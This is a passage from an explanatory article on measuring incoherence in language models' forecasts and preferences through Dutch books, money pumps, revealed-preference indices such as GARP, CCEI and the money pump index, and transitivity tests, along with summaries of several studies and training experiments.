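| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket | 0.4111 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket | 0.3944 |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket | 0.8056 |

The first two events can't both happen, and together they make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's. They add up to only 0.7833. The trader pays 26.11 cents for the two tickets it buys and receives 27.22 cents for the one it sells. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects on one of the tickets it bought and pays out the same amount on the one it sold. Otherwise no ticket pays, so the trader keeps 1.11 cents in both cases.

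The researchers did most of their work with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It lost an average of 0.21 cents per dollar staked, as it would if it gave an event and its complement probabilities adding up to 100.4%. The loss was at least 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least a full cent on 6. Rounding could explain no more than 0.005 cents. Randomness wasn't the main cause either, because the model answered 95% of the questions identically in all five runs.

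GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models. Andrews and Sarkar had picked it partly because early trials suggested it would be, so its score isn't typical. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost an average of 19.9 cents per dollar, which corresponds to giving an event and its complement probabilities that add up to about 140% or 60%. The other models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

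The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The Brier scores also suggest that no model remembered much of the period's returns, though some may have seen them in training. A model that had memorised the returns would do perfectly on both measures.

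Perfectly coherent probabilities can be completely inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### Joint events and irrelevant remarks

The models' losses depended heavily on which questions the researchers asked. Extra questions cannot reduce the trader's best possible profit, because the trader can ignore them. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and added 16 questions that each involved both stocks, the average loss rose by 0.0024, more than the total loss in the basic version.

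To check that this wasn't just the effect of asking more questions, they compared sets of eight questions, each with four about stock A alone and four about both stocks. In the linked sets, the four joint questions split up a single event. For example, the chance that stock A's return is above 1 must equal the sum, over stock B's four bins, of the chance that A's return is above 1 and B's is in that bin. In the other sets, each joint question concerned a different bin for stock A, so no such sum had to hold. The loss was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets. In a similar comparison using two days of the same stock's returns, the difference was 0.0021.

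Changing the wording also made a large difference, even for the same 14 events:

| Change to the question | GPT-OSS-120B's average loss |
|---|---|
| Adding how often past returns fell in each bin | Lower |
| Telling the model to count past returns in each bin and adjust from there | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline about it | Much higher |
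| Asking about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Adding a remark that shouldn't affect the forecast | Usually higher |

The irrelevant remarks included the asker saying that they had drunk coffee that morning and that their phone battery was at 70%. The worst were a statement of optimism and an admittedly uninformed guess that the probability was around 70%. Remarks of this kind could make the loss about ten times larger. A plausible explanation for the guess's effect is that it pulled every answer towards 70%, including the answers for both an event and its complement.

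The model can evidently give consistent probabilities when it sees all the events at once, but that doesn't protect it from a trader who chooses the questions and asks each in a separate session. An agent that calls its comparison layer afresh for every offer has the same weakness.

These results concern one kind of forecast, and the wording experiments covered only one model. Andrews and Sarkar caution that the ranking of the 15 models might change under different wording. But the method works even for forecasts whose accuracy nobody can measure yet. When GPT-OSS-120B forecast returns on a single day two, five or ten years away, its average loss was between 0.007 and 0.008.

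### Separate checks and a logarithmic trader

An earlier test used questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, along with others generated from news articles. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten separate checks, each to a small group of related questions. Four of them were:

| Check | What coherence requires |
|---|---|
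| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | The same probability for A in both wordings |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

Their trader also earns a different kind of profit. It moves the price of an event from the agent's probability p to a new price q, and receives log q − log p if the event happens or log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The measure of incoherence is the largest total it can guarantee across the group. If the agent gives probability p to an event and r to its negation, the guaranteed profit is:

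V = −2 log( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) )

The two measures can rank forecasts differently. Suppose one agent gives 50% and 60% to an event and its negation, and another gives 89% and 1%. Both sums are off by 10 percentage points, so each agent loses 0.05 in Andrews and Sarkar's linear program. The logarithmic trader makes 0.010 from the first agent and 0.057 from the second. It gives more weight to a gap between 1% and 11% than to one between 50% and 60%, which makes sense for rare events such as data breaches.

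Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed when V was at least 0.01, roughly its value in the 50% and 60% case. On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks. It failed 27% of the consequence checks, which are easier to pass because they require only an inequality.

The link between consistency violations and accuracy varied widely between checks. Violations of the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The researchers tested only a small group of forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both tasks.

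They also tried to make a forecaster more coherent by generating related questions and replacing its answer with the price the trader would set. This improved coherence on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other checks.

The trader's guaranteed profit is also a guaranteed improvement in the forecasts' total logarithmic score, but the guarantee covers only the group of answers as a whole. For example, changing 60% for an outage and 60% for no outage to 50% each improves the total score whatever happens, but if there is an outage, the first answer has become less accurate. The corrected forecaster in the experiment returned only one answer from each group, so the guarantee didn't apply.

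### Judging which of two events is likelier

A comparison layer might never give a numerical probability. When asked whether event E is more probable than event F, it picks one or returns no ranking. Its judgements can be incoherent even when they don't form a cycle.

Suppose exactly one of three data centres, A, B and C, will fail. The agent thinks A is more likely to fail than B, but it also thinks "B or C" is more likely than "A or C". No probabilities fit both judgements, because adding C's probability to both A's and B's can't change which is larger.

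A trader gives this agent a ticket on B and a ticket on "A or C". The agent pays a small fee to swap the ticket on B for one on A, which it considers more likely to pay out. It then pays another small fee to swap "A or C" for "B or C". Exactly one of its two tickets will pay out whichever centre fails, both before and after the swaps, so the agent has paid both fees for nothing.

The philosopher Thomas Icard proved a general result of this type in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2016). An agent's comparative probability judgements leave it systematically open to dominance if and only if no standard probability measure, or set of such measures, can represent them. Being open to dominance means that the acts the agent prefers can add up to something worse than an available alternative. Icard describes the argument as inspired by money pumps and Dutch books but importantly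 different from both.

Allowing a set of probability measures accommodates agents that leave some pairs of events unranked. Such an agent might consider several measures reasonable and call E more probable than F only when all of them agree. Like a gap in its preferences, a gap in its judgements of likelihood is therefore not enough to make it exploitable.

An agent can also leave room for doubt in a numerical forecast by quoting a range, buying tickets only at the bottom price and selling only at the top. The statistician Peter Walley showed in 1991 that such an agent avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent forecast fits inside all its ranges. An agent that quotes 45% to 60% for both an outage and no outage is safe from a sure loss, because 50% for each fits.

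### Traders with limited computing power

The linear program needs a constraint for every possible outcome. Andrews and Sarkar's four bins produce four outcomes for one day and 256 for four days, but 20 unrelated yes-or-no events produce more than a million, and each further event doubles the number. Some methods can avoid listing every outcome in some cases, but deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

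Mathematical claims make the problem worse. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as does every mathematical truth. The laws of probability then require an agent to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated it.

A trader with a faster computer could work out the digit and take the agent's money. Since the trader isn't supposed to know anything important that the agent doesn't, a fair test also has to limit how much the trader can calculate.

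Logical induction treats an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices at which traders can bet. The agent sets each price between $0 and $1 and revises it every day, while a separate process slowly publishes proofs. Traders buy and sell shares that are worth $1 if a statement is true. The agent meets the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy can be generated in polynomial time makes unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. Polynomial time means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

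The criterion leads agents to learn patterns before anyone proves them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains intuitively that if the prices never came to reflect a pattern that a fast algorithm can find, a trader could use that algorithm to exploit them. For example, if nobody has a fast way to predict distant digits of π, the agent learns to give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. In the limit, its probabilities become fully coherent.

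Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. The program combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing to gain either.

But the criterion excludes only unlimited profits, so a trader may still take some money from the agent. The program also uses its resources inefficiently, and the guarantees give little assurance of how good its prices will be by any particular day. Its designers call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

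### A ladder of traders

A more practical restriction limits how many claims the trader can combine in one set of bets. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint without outside peer review, ranks such traders by level. A level-2 trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two different wordings. A level-3 trader can also use logical patterns that involve three claims.

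Suppose a model says there is a 90% chance that mountain X is higher than Y, a 90% chance that Y is higher than Z, and only a 50% chance that X is higher than Z. If it gives the negations 10%, 10% and 50%, a level-2 trader finds nothing to exploit. But the chance that at least one of the first two claims is false is at most 20%, so the third should have a probability of at least 80%. A level-3 trader sells the model a third of a ticket on each of the first two claims and buys a third of a ticket on the last, for a guaranteed profit of at least 10 cents per dollar staked.

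The best available profit never falls from one level to the next, and it eventually reaches the full amount given by de Finetti's theorem. At any fixed level, the time needed to check all the bets grows only polynomially with the number of claims. Most of Paleka and colleagues' checks resemble the lower levels, while Andrews and Sarkar calculated the full amount for a small set of events.

Dragonevskiy proposes measuring how well a model understands a set of words by how little traders can win by betting against its stated probabilities. This is a narrow sense of understanding, and he concedes that a consistent believer in a flat earth would pass.

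He also argues that training a model to predict text can make its probabilities for a claim depend on the wording. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give the claim a 70% chance in one style and 30% in the other. A trader could sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents and buy it back for 30 cents, for a sure profit of 40 cents. A larger model or more data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

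Dragonevskiy accepts that using style as evidence of who is writing is rational for predicting the training data. But asking a question in Russian instead of English gives the model no evidence about the answer.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy first tested four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. He had planned to abandon the project if the median loss within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model. The highest median was 0.024. He accepted that result, then looked for incoherence between formats. When he asked for the same judgement as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, the average loss was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest.

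He then trained the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on factual questions while penalising it for the profit a level-2 trader could make. Losses on negations almost disappeared, but two of the four training runs failed. In one type of failure, the model gave every claim a 50% chance. In another, it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little relation to the truth.

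The next version added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Later he also tested that penalty without the trader:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Median loss on negations | Average loss between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Questions and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Questions, accuracy penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

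The accuracy penalty accounts for some of the improvement on negations, but only the trader penalty reduced the loss between formats. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85% with both penalties and 83% with neither. Eight of the ten training runs met the study's standard for stability. Similar training also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family.

In all ten runs, a model trained against a level-2 trader also became more coherent at level 3, on chains like the one about the three mountains, although it had never trained on them. His theory had predicted that it wouldn't.

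In another experiment, a small neural network replaced the fixed trader. It had to divide its money between real Dutch books and decoys that could never guarantee a profit, without being told which was which. It learned to put 75% of its money on the real ones, up from about half. The main method was less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on factual questions. This did not happen in four later runs with different settings, but four runs are too few to show that the new settings reliably prevent it.

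The most serious problem is in the original measurements, where the 7-billion-parameter model's low loss was at least partly a product of extreme confidence. Its median loss within a single format was almost zero, which had looked like a sign that larger models are more coherent. Dragonevskiy later measured how confident its answers were, on a scale from 0 for a 50% probability to 1 for complete certainty, and the model was close to 1 on almost everything. A model that gives one claim 100% and its negation 0% passes the negation check whether or not the claim is true. SmolLM3-3B, from a different model family, didn't show this pattern and was much more confident about real places and people than about invented ones.

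A forecaster that answers 50% to every question can also look coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that it passes their negation and paraphrase checks, but it fails the conditional check, because its other answers imply a 25% chance (half of 50%) that both events happen, and it gives 50%. A tester can therefore catch this forecaster with conditional questions, without knowing any answers. But no test of coherence can catch a forecaster that is certain, consistent and wrong, so a tester also needs some questions with known answers.

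## Measuring how much a trader could extract

The largest sure profit from a Dutch book measures how far an agent's probabilities contradict one another. A tester can measure contradictions among preferences in a similar way, but needs to know more than which option the agent picks, because a preference cycle alone doesn't show whether a trader could take a cent or a thousand dollars on each round.

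### Searching for a cycle

Suppose a tester has recorded an agent's strict choices between pairs of contracts. The tester draws an arrow from X to Y whenever the agent would swap X for Y. A preference cycle is a route along the arrows that ends where it began.

A computer can find a cycle in an agent's preferences by depth-first search. It starts at any contract and follows arrows, each pointing to a contract the agent prefers, while keeping a list of the contracts on its current route. If an arrow leads back to a contract on the list, the search has found a cycle. If it reaches a contract with no untried arrows, it crosses that contract off, steps back and tries another arrow. If it crosses off every contract without finding a cycle, the order in which it crossed them off ranks them from best to worst.

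The search is fast because it follows each arrow only once. Collecting the choices takes longer, since 1,000 contracts make 499,500 pairs. If the agent strictly ranks every pair, the tester only has to check groups of three. For example, if the arrows run from A to B to C to D and back to A, the arrow between A and C completes a cycle of three whichever way it points.

### Putting an amount on each swap

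To measure the trader's profit, the tester labels each arrow with an amount w(X, Y), the most the agent would pay to swap X for Y. The amount is negative if the agent would swap only in return for money. The trader profits if the amounts around some loop add up to more than zero.

Suppose the agent would pay up to $5 to swap A for B and up to $3 to swap B for C, and would swap C for A if it received at least $6:

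| Stage | Agent holds | Payment | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | | $100 |
| After trade 1 | B | Agent pays $5 | $95 |
| After trade 2 | C | Agent pays $3 | $92 |
| After trade 3 | A | Trader pays $6 | $98 |

The agent ranks the contracts C ≻ B ≻ A, so a search for cycles finds none. The trader still gains $5 + $3 − $6 = $2, because the agent values C at $8 more than A when it trades through B, but at only $6 more when it compares the two directly.

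A cycle does appear if the options include money. When prices are slightly better for the agent, it strictly prefers B with $95.50 to A with $100, C with $93 to B with $95.50, and A with $99.50 to C with $93. It also prefers A with $100 to A with $99.50, which completes the cycle.

A trader can profit from a loop of just two contracts. An agent that would pay $5 to swap A for B, but would accept $4 to swap back, loses $1 each time it completes the loop. If it demanded $7 to swap back, the trader would have nothing to gain.

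### When no loop is profitable

Suppose the agent has an amount for every swap. No loop is profitable exactly when there is a function u, giving each option a number, such that for every swap:

w(X, Y) ≤ u(Y) − u(X)

If such a function exists, the differences in u cancel out around any loop, so the amounts can't add up to more than zero.

The converse follows from a standard result about shortest paths. *Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles* (Teo and Vohra, 2003) uses the same result to prove a related theorem about consumers. If the arrow from X to Y has length −w(X, Y), a profitable loop has negative length. When there are no such loops, every option Y has a shortest route from A, and u(Y) is minus the length of that route, which is the most a trader could collect while taking the agent from A to Y. One way to reach Y is to go to X first and then swap X for Y, so u(Y) is at least u(X) +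 w(X, Y), as the inequality requires.

If the agent in the example demanded $9 to give up C for A, and demanded at least as much to reverse each of the other swaps as it would pay to make them, we could set u(A) = 0, u(B) = 5 and u(C) = 8. When it demands only $6, no function works, because u(C) would have to be at least 8 above u(A) but no more than 6 above it.

A shortest-path algorithm finds either the function or a profitable loop. It sets u(A) to 0, then raises u(Y) whenever it finds a higher value of u(X) + w(X, Y). In the example, it sets u(B) to 5 and u(C) to 8, then raises u(A) from 0 to 8 − 6 = 2, so the trader can collect $2 by leading the agent through swaps that start and end at A. With n options, if any value is still rising in the nth round, there is a profitable loop, which can be found by tracing back the swaps that caused the increases. The number of steps grows with the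 cube of n.

### Amounts that depend on wealth

As in the simple money pump, the calculation assumes that the agent decides on each swap in isolation, that the trader can supply every option, and that the options don't change. It also assumes that the amounts don't depend on how much money the agent has.

Suppose the tester asks about each swap separately and tells the agent each time that it has $100. A coherent agent could give the same three answers as before. For example, it might value A with m dollars at m, B with m dollars at 43 + 0.6m, and C with m dollars at m + 6. It would then pay $5 to swap A for B and $3 to swap B for C, and would demand $6 to swap C for A.

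But in a real series of trades, the agent has only $95 once it holds B, and with that balance it would pay only $1 for C. It then receives $6 for returning to A and ends with the $100 it started with. The tester can avoid this mistake by carrying the agent's balance over from one question to the next.

If an agent's preferences are quasilinear, meaning that it values an option together with m dollars at u(option) + m, the amount it would pay to swap one option for another doesn't depend on its wealth. This is a reasonable approximation for a company paying small fees out of a large budget.

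### Testing purchases

Economists usually have records of what people bought at different prices, not of what they would pay for each swap. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a simple example with two goods, which could be units of computing and storage:

| | Computing price | Storage price | Agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
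|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 computing, 2 storage | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 computing, 1 storage | $5 | $4 |

Each week, the agent could have saved $1 by buying the other week's bundle. A trader can sell the agent the bundle it wants for $5 each week and buy the other for $4. If the trader starts with the bundle the agent wants in week 1, it finishes with the same bundle and $2 more.

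These purchases violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Under GARP, buying one bundle when another costs no more is evidence that the agent likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle is strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought it and had money left for more. GARP forbids any cycle of these preferences that contains a strict one.

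Afriat's theorem (1967) states that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they could have come from maximising some continuous and increasing utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, survey its many extensions. Beggs, in *Afriat and arbitrage*, proves the theorem from the idea that a rational consumer shouldn't be vulnerable to arbitrage.

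GARP is a weaker condition than having no profitable loop, because the utility function may value a dollar differently at each purchase. Suppose an agent buys one unit of storage at $1, then receives a bigger budget and buys two units at $2 each. GARP holds, because the agent couldn't afford two units the first time. But a trader could buy two units at $1 each and sell one to the agent at that price. When the price rises to $2, the trader could buy one more unit and sell the agent two. The trader spends $4, collects $5 and has no stock left.

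Lanier and colleagues count this dollar as a departure from rationality. They define the total money pump as the most a trader could make by buying the agent's bundles in a different order, and prove that it is zero exactly when quasilinear preferences could explain the purchases. Otherwise, it equals the least utility, in dollars, that an agent with quasilinear preferences could have wasted. This measure seems fair for an agent that could have bought storage early, but not for one that had only $1 to spend at the time.

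Lanier and colleagues show that a trader who knows only how often each set of prices and each bundle comes up can, in the long run, make as much per period as one who foresees everything.

### Two measures of a violation

Economists most often measure violations of GARP with the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. The index allows for some waste by treating another bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the violations disappear. In the two-week example, each alternative cost 80% of what the agent spent, so the CCEI is 0.8.

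In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed using the trader's profit instead. Their money pump index is the profit from a cycle divided by the agent's spending in that cycle. Here it is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

The measures can diverge sharply, because the CCEI depends on the weakest link in the cycle while the money pump index adds up all the links. Suppose the agent had chosen differently in week 1, so that week 1's bundle would have cost nearly $5 in week 2:

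| Cost of week 1's bundle in week 2 | GARP | 1 − CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | Violated | 0.2 | 20% |
| $4.99 | Violated | 0.002 | 10.1% |
| $5.00 | Violated | 0 | 10% |
| $5.01 | Satisfied | 0 | 0% |

At exactly $5, the CCEI is perfect although the purchases still violate GARP. Echenique and colleagues constructed a case where the CCEI is also perfect but the trader could take almost everything the agent spends. The money pump index, by contrast, can be too sensitive to small changes, since a difference of two cents can make a 10% loss vanish.

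### Purchases with several cycles

A longer record can contain many overlapping cycles. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases. Each row shows what the three bundles cost at the time of one purchase:

| | Bundle 1 | Bundle 2 | Bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | $11 (bought) | $8 | $15 |
| Purchase 2 | $7 | $9 (bought) | $8 |
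| Purchase 3 | $12 | $13 | $15 (bought) |

The cycle between bundles 1 and 2 gives the trader 25% of the spending involved, the cycle between 2 and 3 gives 12.5%, and the cycle through all three gives 20%. The average is about 19.2%. The total money pump is $7, which the trader earns from the cycle through all three.

Another measure, the minimum cost index, is the lowest cost of removing enough preferences to break every cycle. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) describes it as responding to both the number and severity of violations. In Kader's example, the cheapest way to break every cycle is to ignore the agent's preferences for bundle 2 over each of the other two bundles, which account for $2 and $1 of the trader's gains. Together they make up $3 of the $35 total, or 8.6%.

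Calculating the average money pump index exactly is NP-hard, whereas linear programming gives the total money pump quickly. Because 26 purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, Kader estimates the average by putting the purchases in a random order, checking a set of cycles built from that order, and repeating this about 1,200 times. The estimate corrects for short cycles coming up more often than long ones, but it could still fail on a record whose only violations were in very long cycles.

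Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households. They found that 396 households violated GARP, but the typical index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. They couldn't rule out that errors in the recorded prices explained the violations, although their test tends to miss real violations. Kader's estimate for the same households, which uses cycles of every length, also averages about 6%.

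### Using these measures on AI models

Andrews proposes using such tests to evaluate and train language models. A tester gives the model a role and a budget, varies the prices, and asks it to divide the money among several goods. The tester then calculates 1 − CCEI and reports it as a score or uses it as a penalty in training. The method requires no answer key or human ratings, and a program can generate as many questions as the tester needs.

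By Afriat's theorem, if the answers satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them all, so no other test of the same answers could show that they are inconsistent with maximising utility. Checking a few selected properties can't guarantee this.

Andrews prefers the CCEI for training because it changes smoothly with the model's answers, unlike the money pump index. To avoid ties, he suggests drawing prices at random from a continuous range. If the model spends its whole budget and each answer depends only on its own question, exact ties have zero probability, so a CCEI of 1 means the answers satisfy GARP.

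Andrews also describes a test that combines preferences with beliefs. The model divides a budget among investments that each pay out in a different state of the world, such as a boom or a recession. The tester then uses a condition published by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito in 2015 to check whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money (with each extra dollar worth no more than the last) could explain every choice. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study applying this kind of test to language models. He suggests weaker alternatives because the condition excludes aversion to unknown odds, which he thinks some people might want in an AI system.

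A model can reduce these penalties to zero without choosing well. For example, one that always spent its whole budget on the first good listed would satisfy GARP as long as the goods stayed in the same order. Andrews accepts that coherent choices can serve terrible goals, and intends the penalties to supplement other training signals.

### Random answers and the order of the options

A tester who asks about each pair only once may find cycles that are due to chance. If an agent is indifferent among three options and picks at random, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so it appears to have cyclic preferences a quarter of the time.

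Occasional errors have a similar effect. Suppose an agent has a consistent ranking but gives the wrong answer in 10% of comparisons. Any three options then have a 9% chance of appearing to form a cycle. Ten options contain 120 groups of three, so the tester should expect about 11 false cycles.

The order in which options are listed can also create a cycle. An agent that always picks the first option will choose A from "A or B?", B from "B or C?" and C from "C or A?". *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) therefore asked about each pair in both orders, with ten random seeds per order, and pooled the 20 answers.

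Pooling answers across option orders makes an agent that always picks the first option look indifferent, which is a fair description of its preferences. But a trader who writes the offers can list the new contract first every time and charge for each swap. A test of exploitability should therefore vary the wording and order of the offers. Andrews counts contradictions between different descriptions of the same problem as violations, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences change with how the options are presented.

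Mistakes in reasoning can look like preferences too. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate what a model values separately from its tendency to plan only one step ahead, repeat its last action or choose at random. They argue that without this separation, a model that plans badly might look selfish.

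### Transitivity when choices are random

When answers vary, a tester can apply transitivity to the probability of each choice. Write P(A, B) for the probability that the agent picks A over B. Song and colleagues use two versions:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least ½, then P(A, C) is also at least ½.
- The mixture model: each answer comes from a complete, transitive ranking that the agent draws at random. For up to five options, this is equivalent to requiring P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1 for every three options, in every order.

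An agent can satisfy either condition without the other:

| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Satisfied | Violated |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Violated | Satisfied |

The purchasing agent would produce the last row if it picked price, speed or reliability at random for each comparison and chose the better contract on that criterion. Each answer would follow a consistent ranking, but the agent's most likely choices would still form the original cycle.

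This agent could be pumped even if it satisfied the mixture model. If it picks a new criterion for each offer, it accepts each swap in the simple pump with probability two-thirds, so a trader who repeats refused offers collects one fee per 1.5 offers on average. If it instead picked one criterion at the start of each session and kept to it, no trader could pump it within a session, but its answers across many sessions would have the same probabilities as those of an agent that picks a new criterion each time. To tell the two agents apart, the tester has to ask several questions in one session.

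Both conditions are strict. Song and colleagues note that with five options, only 12% of all sets of probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% satisfy the mixture model. The 12% comes from counting the patterns of which option is likelier to win each pair. Five options make ten pairs, so there are 1,024 patterns, and only 120 of them match a ranking.

The tester still has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of answers. If the agent picks A over C in 9 of 20 trials, the true probability of picking A could easily be above ½. Song and colleagues compared how well the answers fitted each condition with how well they fitted an unrestricted model, which allowed any probabilities. They counted a violation only when the evidence favoured the unrestricted model by more than about three to one.

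### Too few questions

A test can also miss real inconsistency. Comparing A with B and B with C can't reveal a cycle unless the tester also compares A with C. Likewise, two purchases can't violate GARP if everything the agent could afford the first time would have cost less than its budget the second time.

One way to check a test is to see how often random choices pass it. In the two-week example, suppose the agent divided its $5 at random between computing and storage each week. It would violate GARP only if each week's bundle was affordable in the other week. That is true of a third of the possible bundles each week, so the agent would violate GARP one time in nine and pass 89% of the time.

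Inconsistent choices become visible only when prices vary a lot relative to the agent's budget. Echenique and colleagues describe this as a concern for the whole field, because most studies find few violations of GARP. Andrews points out that an early test of GPT-3.5 used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Longer tests are much easier to run on language models than on people.

### An agent that learns between choices

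An agent that reasons correctly from limited information can also make cyclic choices. MacIver's blog post *Implication chains and probability* describes an agent that picks one of two claims and earns a reward if that claim is true. Before each choice, the agent learns the probability that there is a valid argument from one claim to the other.

Suppose the agent initially gives claim 1 a 20% chance of being true and claims 2 and 3 a 1% chance each, and treats them as independent. There is a 96% chance of a valid argument from claim 1 to claim 2, and the same from claim 2 to claim 3. (MacIver gives each argument an 89% chance, but with independent claims that produces no cycle.)

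If claim 1 implies claim 2, it can be true only when the unlikely claim 2 is true as well, so its probability falls sharply. The argument from claim 1 to claim 3 depends on both steps, so it has only a 92% chance of being valid. In the other 8% of cases, claim 1 keeps its original 20%. This is enough to change the agent's choice:

| Comparison | Probability of the first claim | Probability of the second claim | Choice |
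|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 or 2 | 1.04% | 1.24% | Claim 2 |
| Claim 2 or 3 | 0.05% | 1.01% | Claim 3 |
| Claim 1 or 3 | 1.80% | 1.23% | Claim 1 |

MacIver argues that this cycle doesn't make the agent exploitable, because the agent updates its beliefs as it makes choices. Suppose a trader charges it to swap claim 1 for claim 2, and then claim 2 for claim 3. The agent has now learned about both arguments and can combine them. The same calculation now gives probabilities of about 0.8%, 0.1% and 1.0% for the three claims, so the agent refuses to swap claim 3 for claim 1.

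An agent that forgot each argument after choosing would accept that swap, and the trader could start again. A tester who asks each question in a separate session will find the same cycle in both agents. To find out whether a trader could exploit an agent, the tester has to make the offers in sequence and let the agent keep whatever memory it would have in normal use.

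## What tests of language models' preferences have found

In most tests of language models' preferences, researchers ask many separate questions and look for contradictions among the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made each model choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 510 outcomes in 30 categories that ranged from films and sports to legal rights for AIs. According to the summary in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), the choices were stable over repeated questions and coherent, meaning that they were transitive and fit a single utility function, and larger, more capable models were more coherent. Andrews adds that the goals behind those choices were sometimes unappealing.

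### Making one option better

Ajayi and colleagues object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They wanted to know whether the preferences would extend to new options. For example, a model that prefers contract A at $1,000 to contract B should also prefer A⁺, the same contract at $990, to B. If it prefers A⁺ to A but picks B over A⁺, its choices form a cycle:

A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A⁺

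A trader could charge this model to swap A⁺ for B and then B for A, leaving the model with a worse version of its original contract.

To test for such reversals, the researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list that had a property they could strengthen or weaken. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders that needed revision. The team then had another model, GPT-5.5, compare and rank the steps, and kept the 100 of 146 ladders that passed all its checks.

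They compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. Each model therefore has 3,000 curves, one for each combination of a ladder and a statement, showing how often the model picks each of the seven steps over that statement. A curve passes if it never falls as the steps get better, so one that climbs from 10% to 90% but dips from 50% to 45% on the way fails.

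| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Size helped much less reliably, since Mini beat the full model in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They suggest that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) may make the small model more coherent than the larger one, but say this needs more research.

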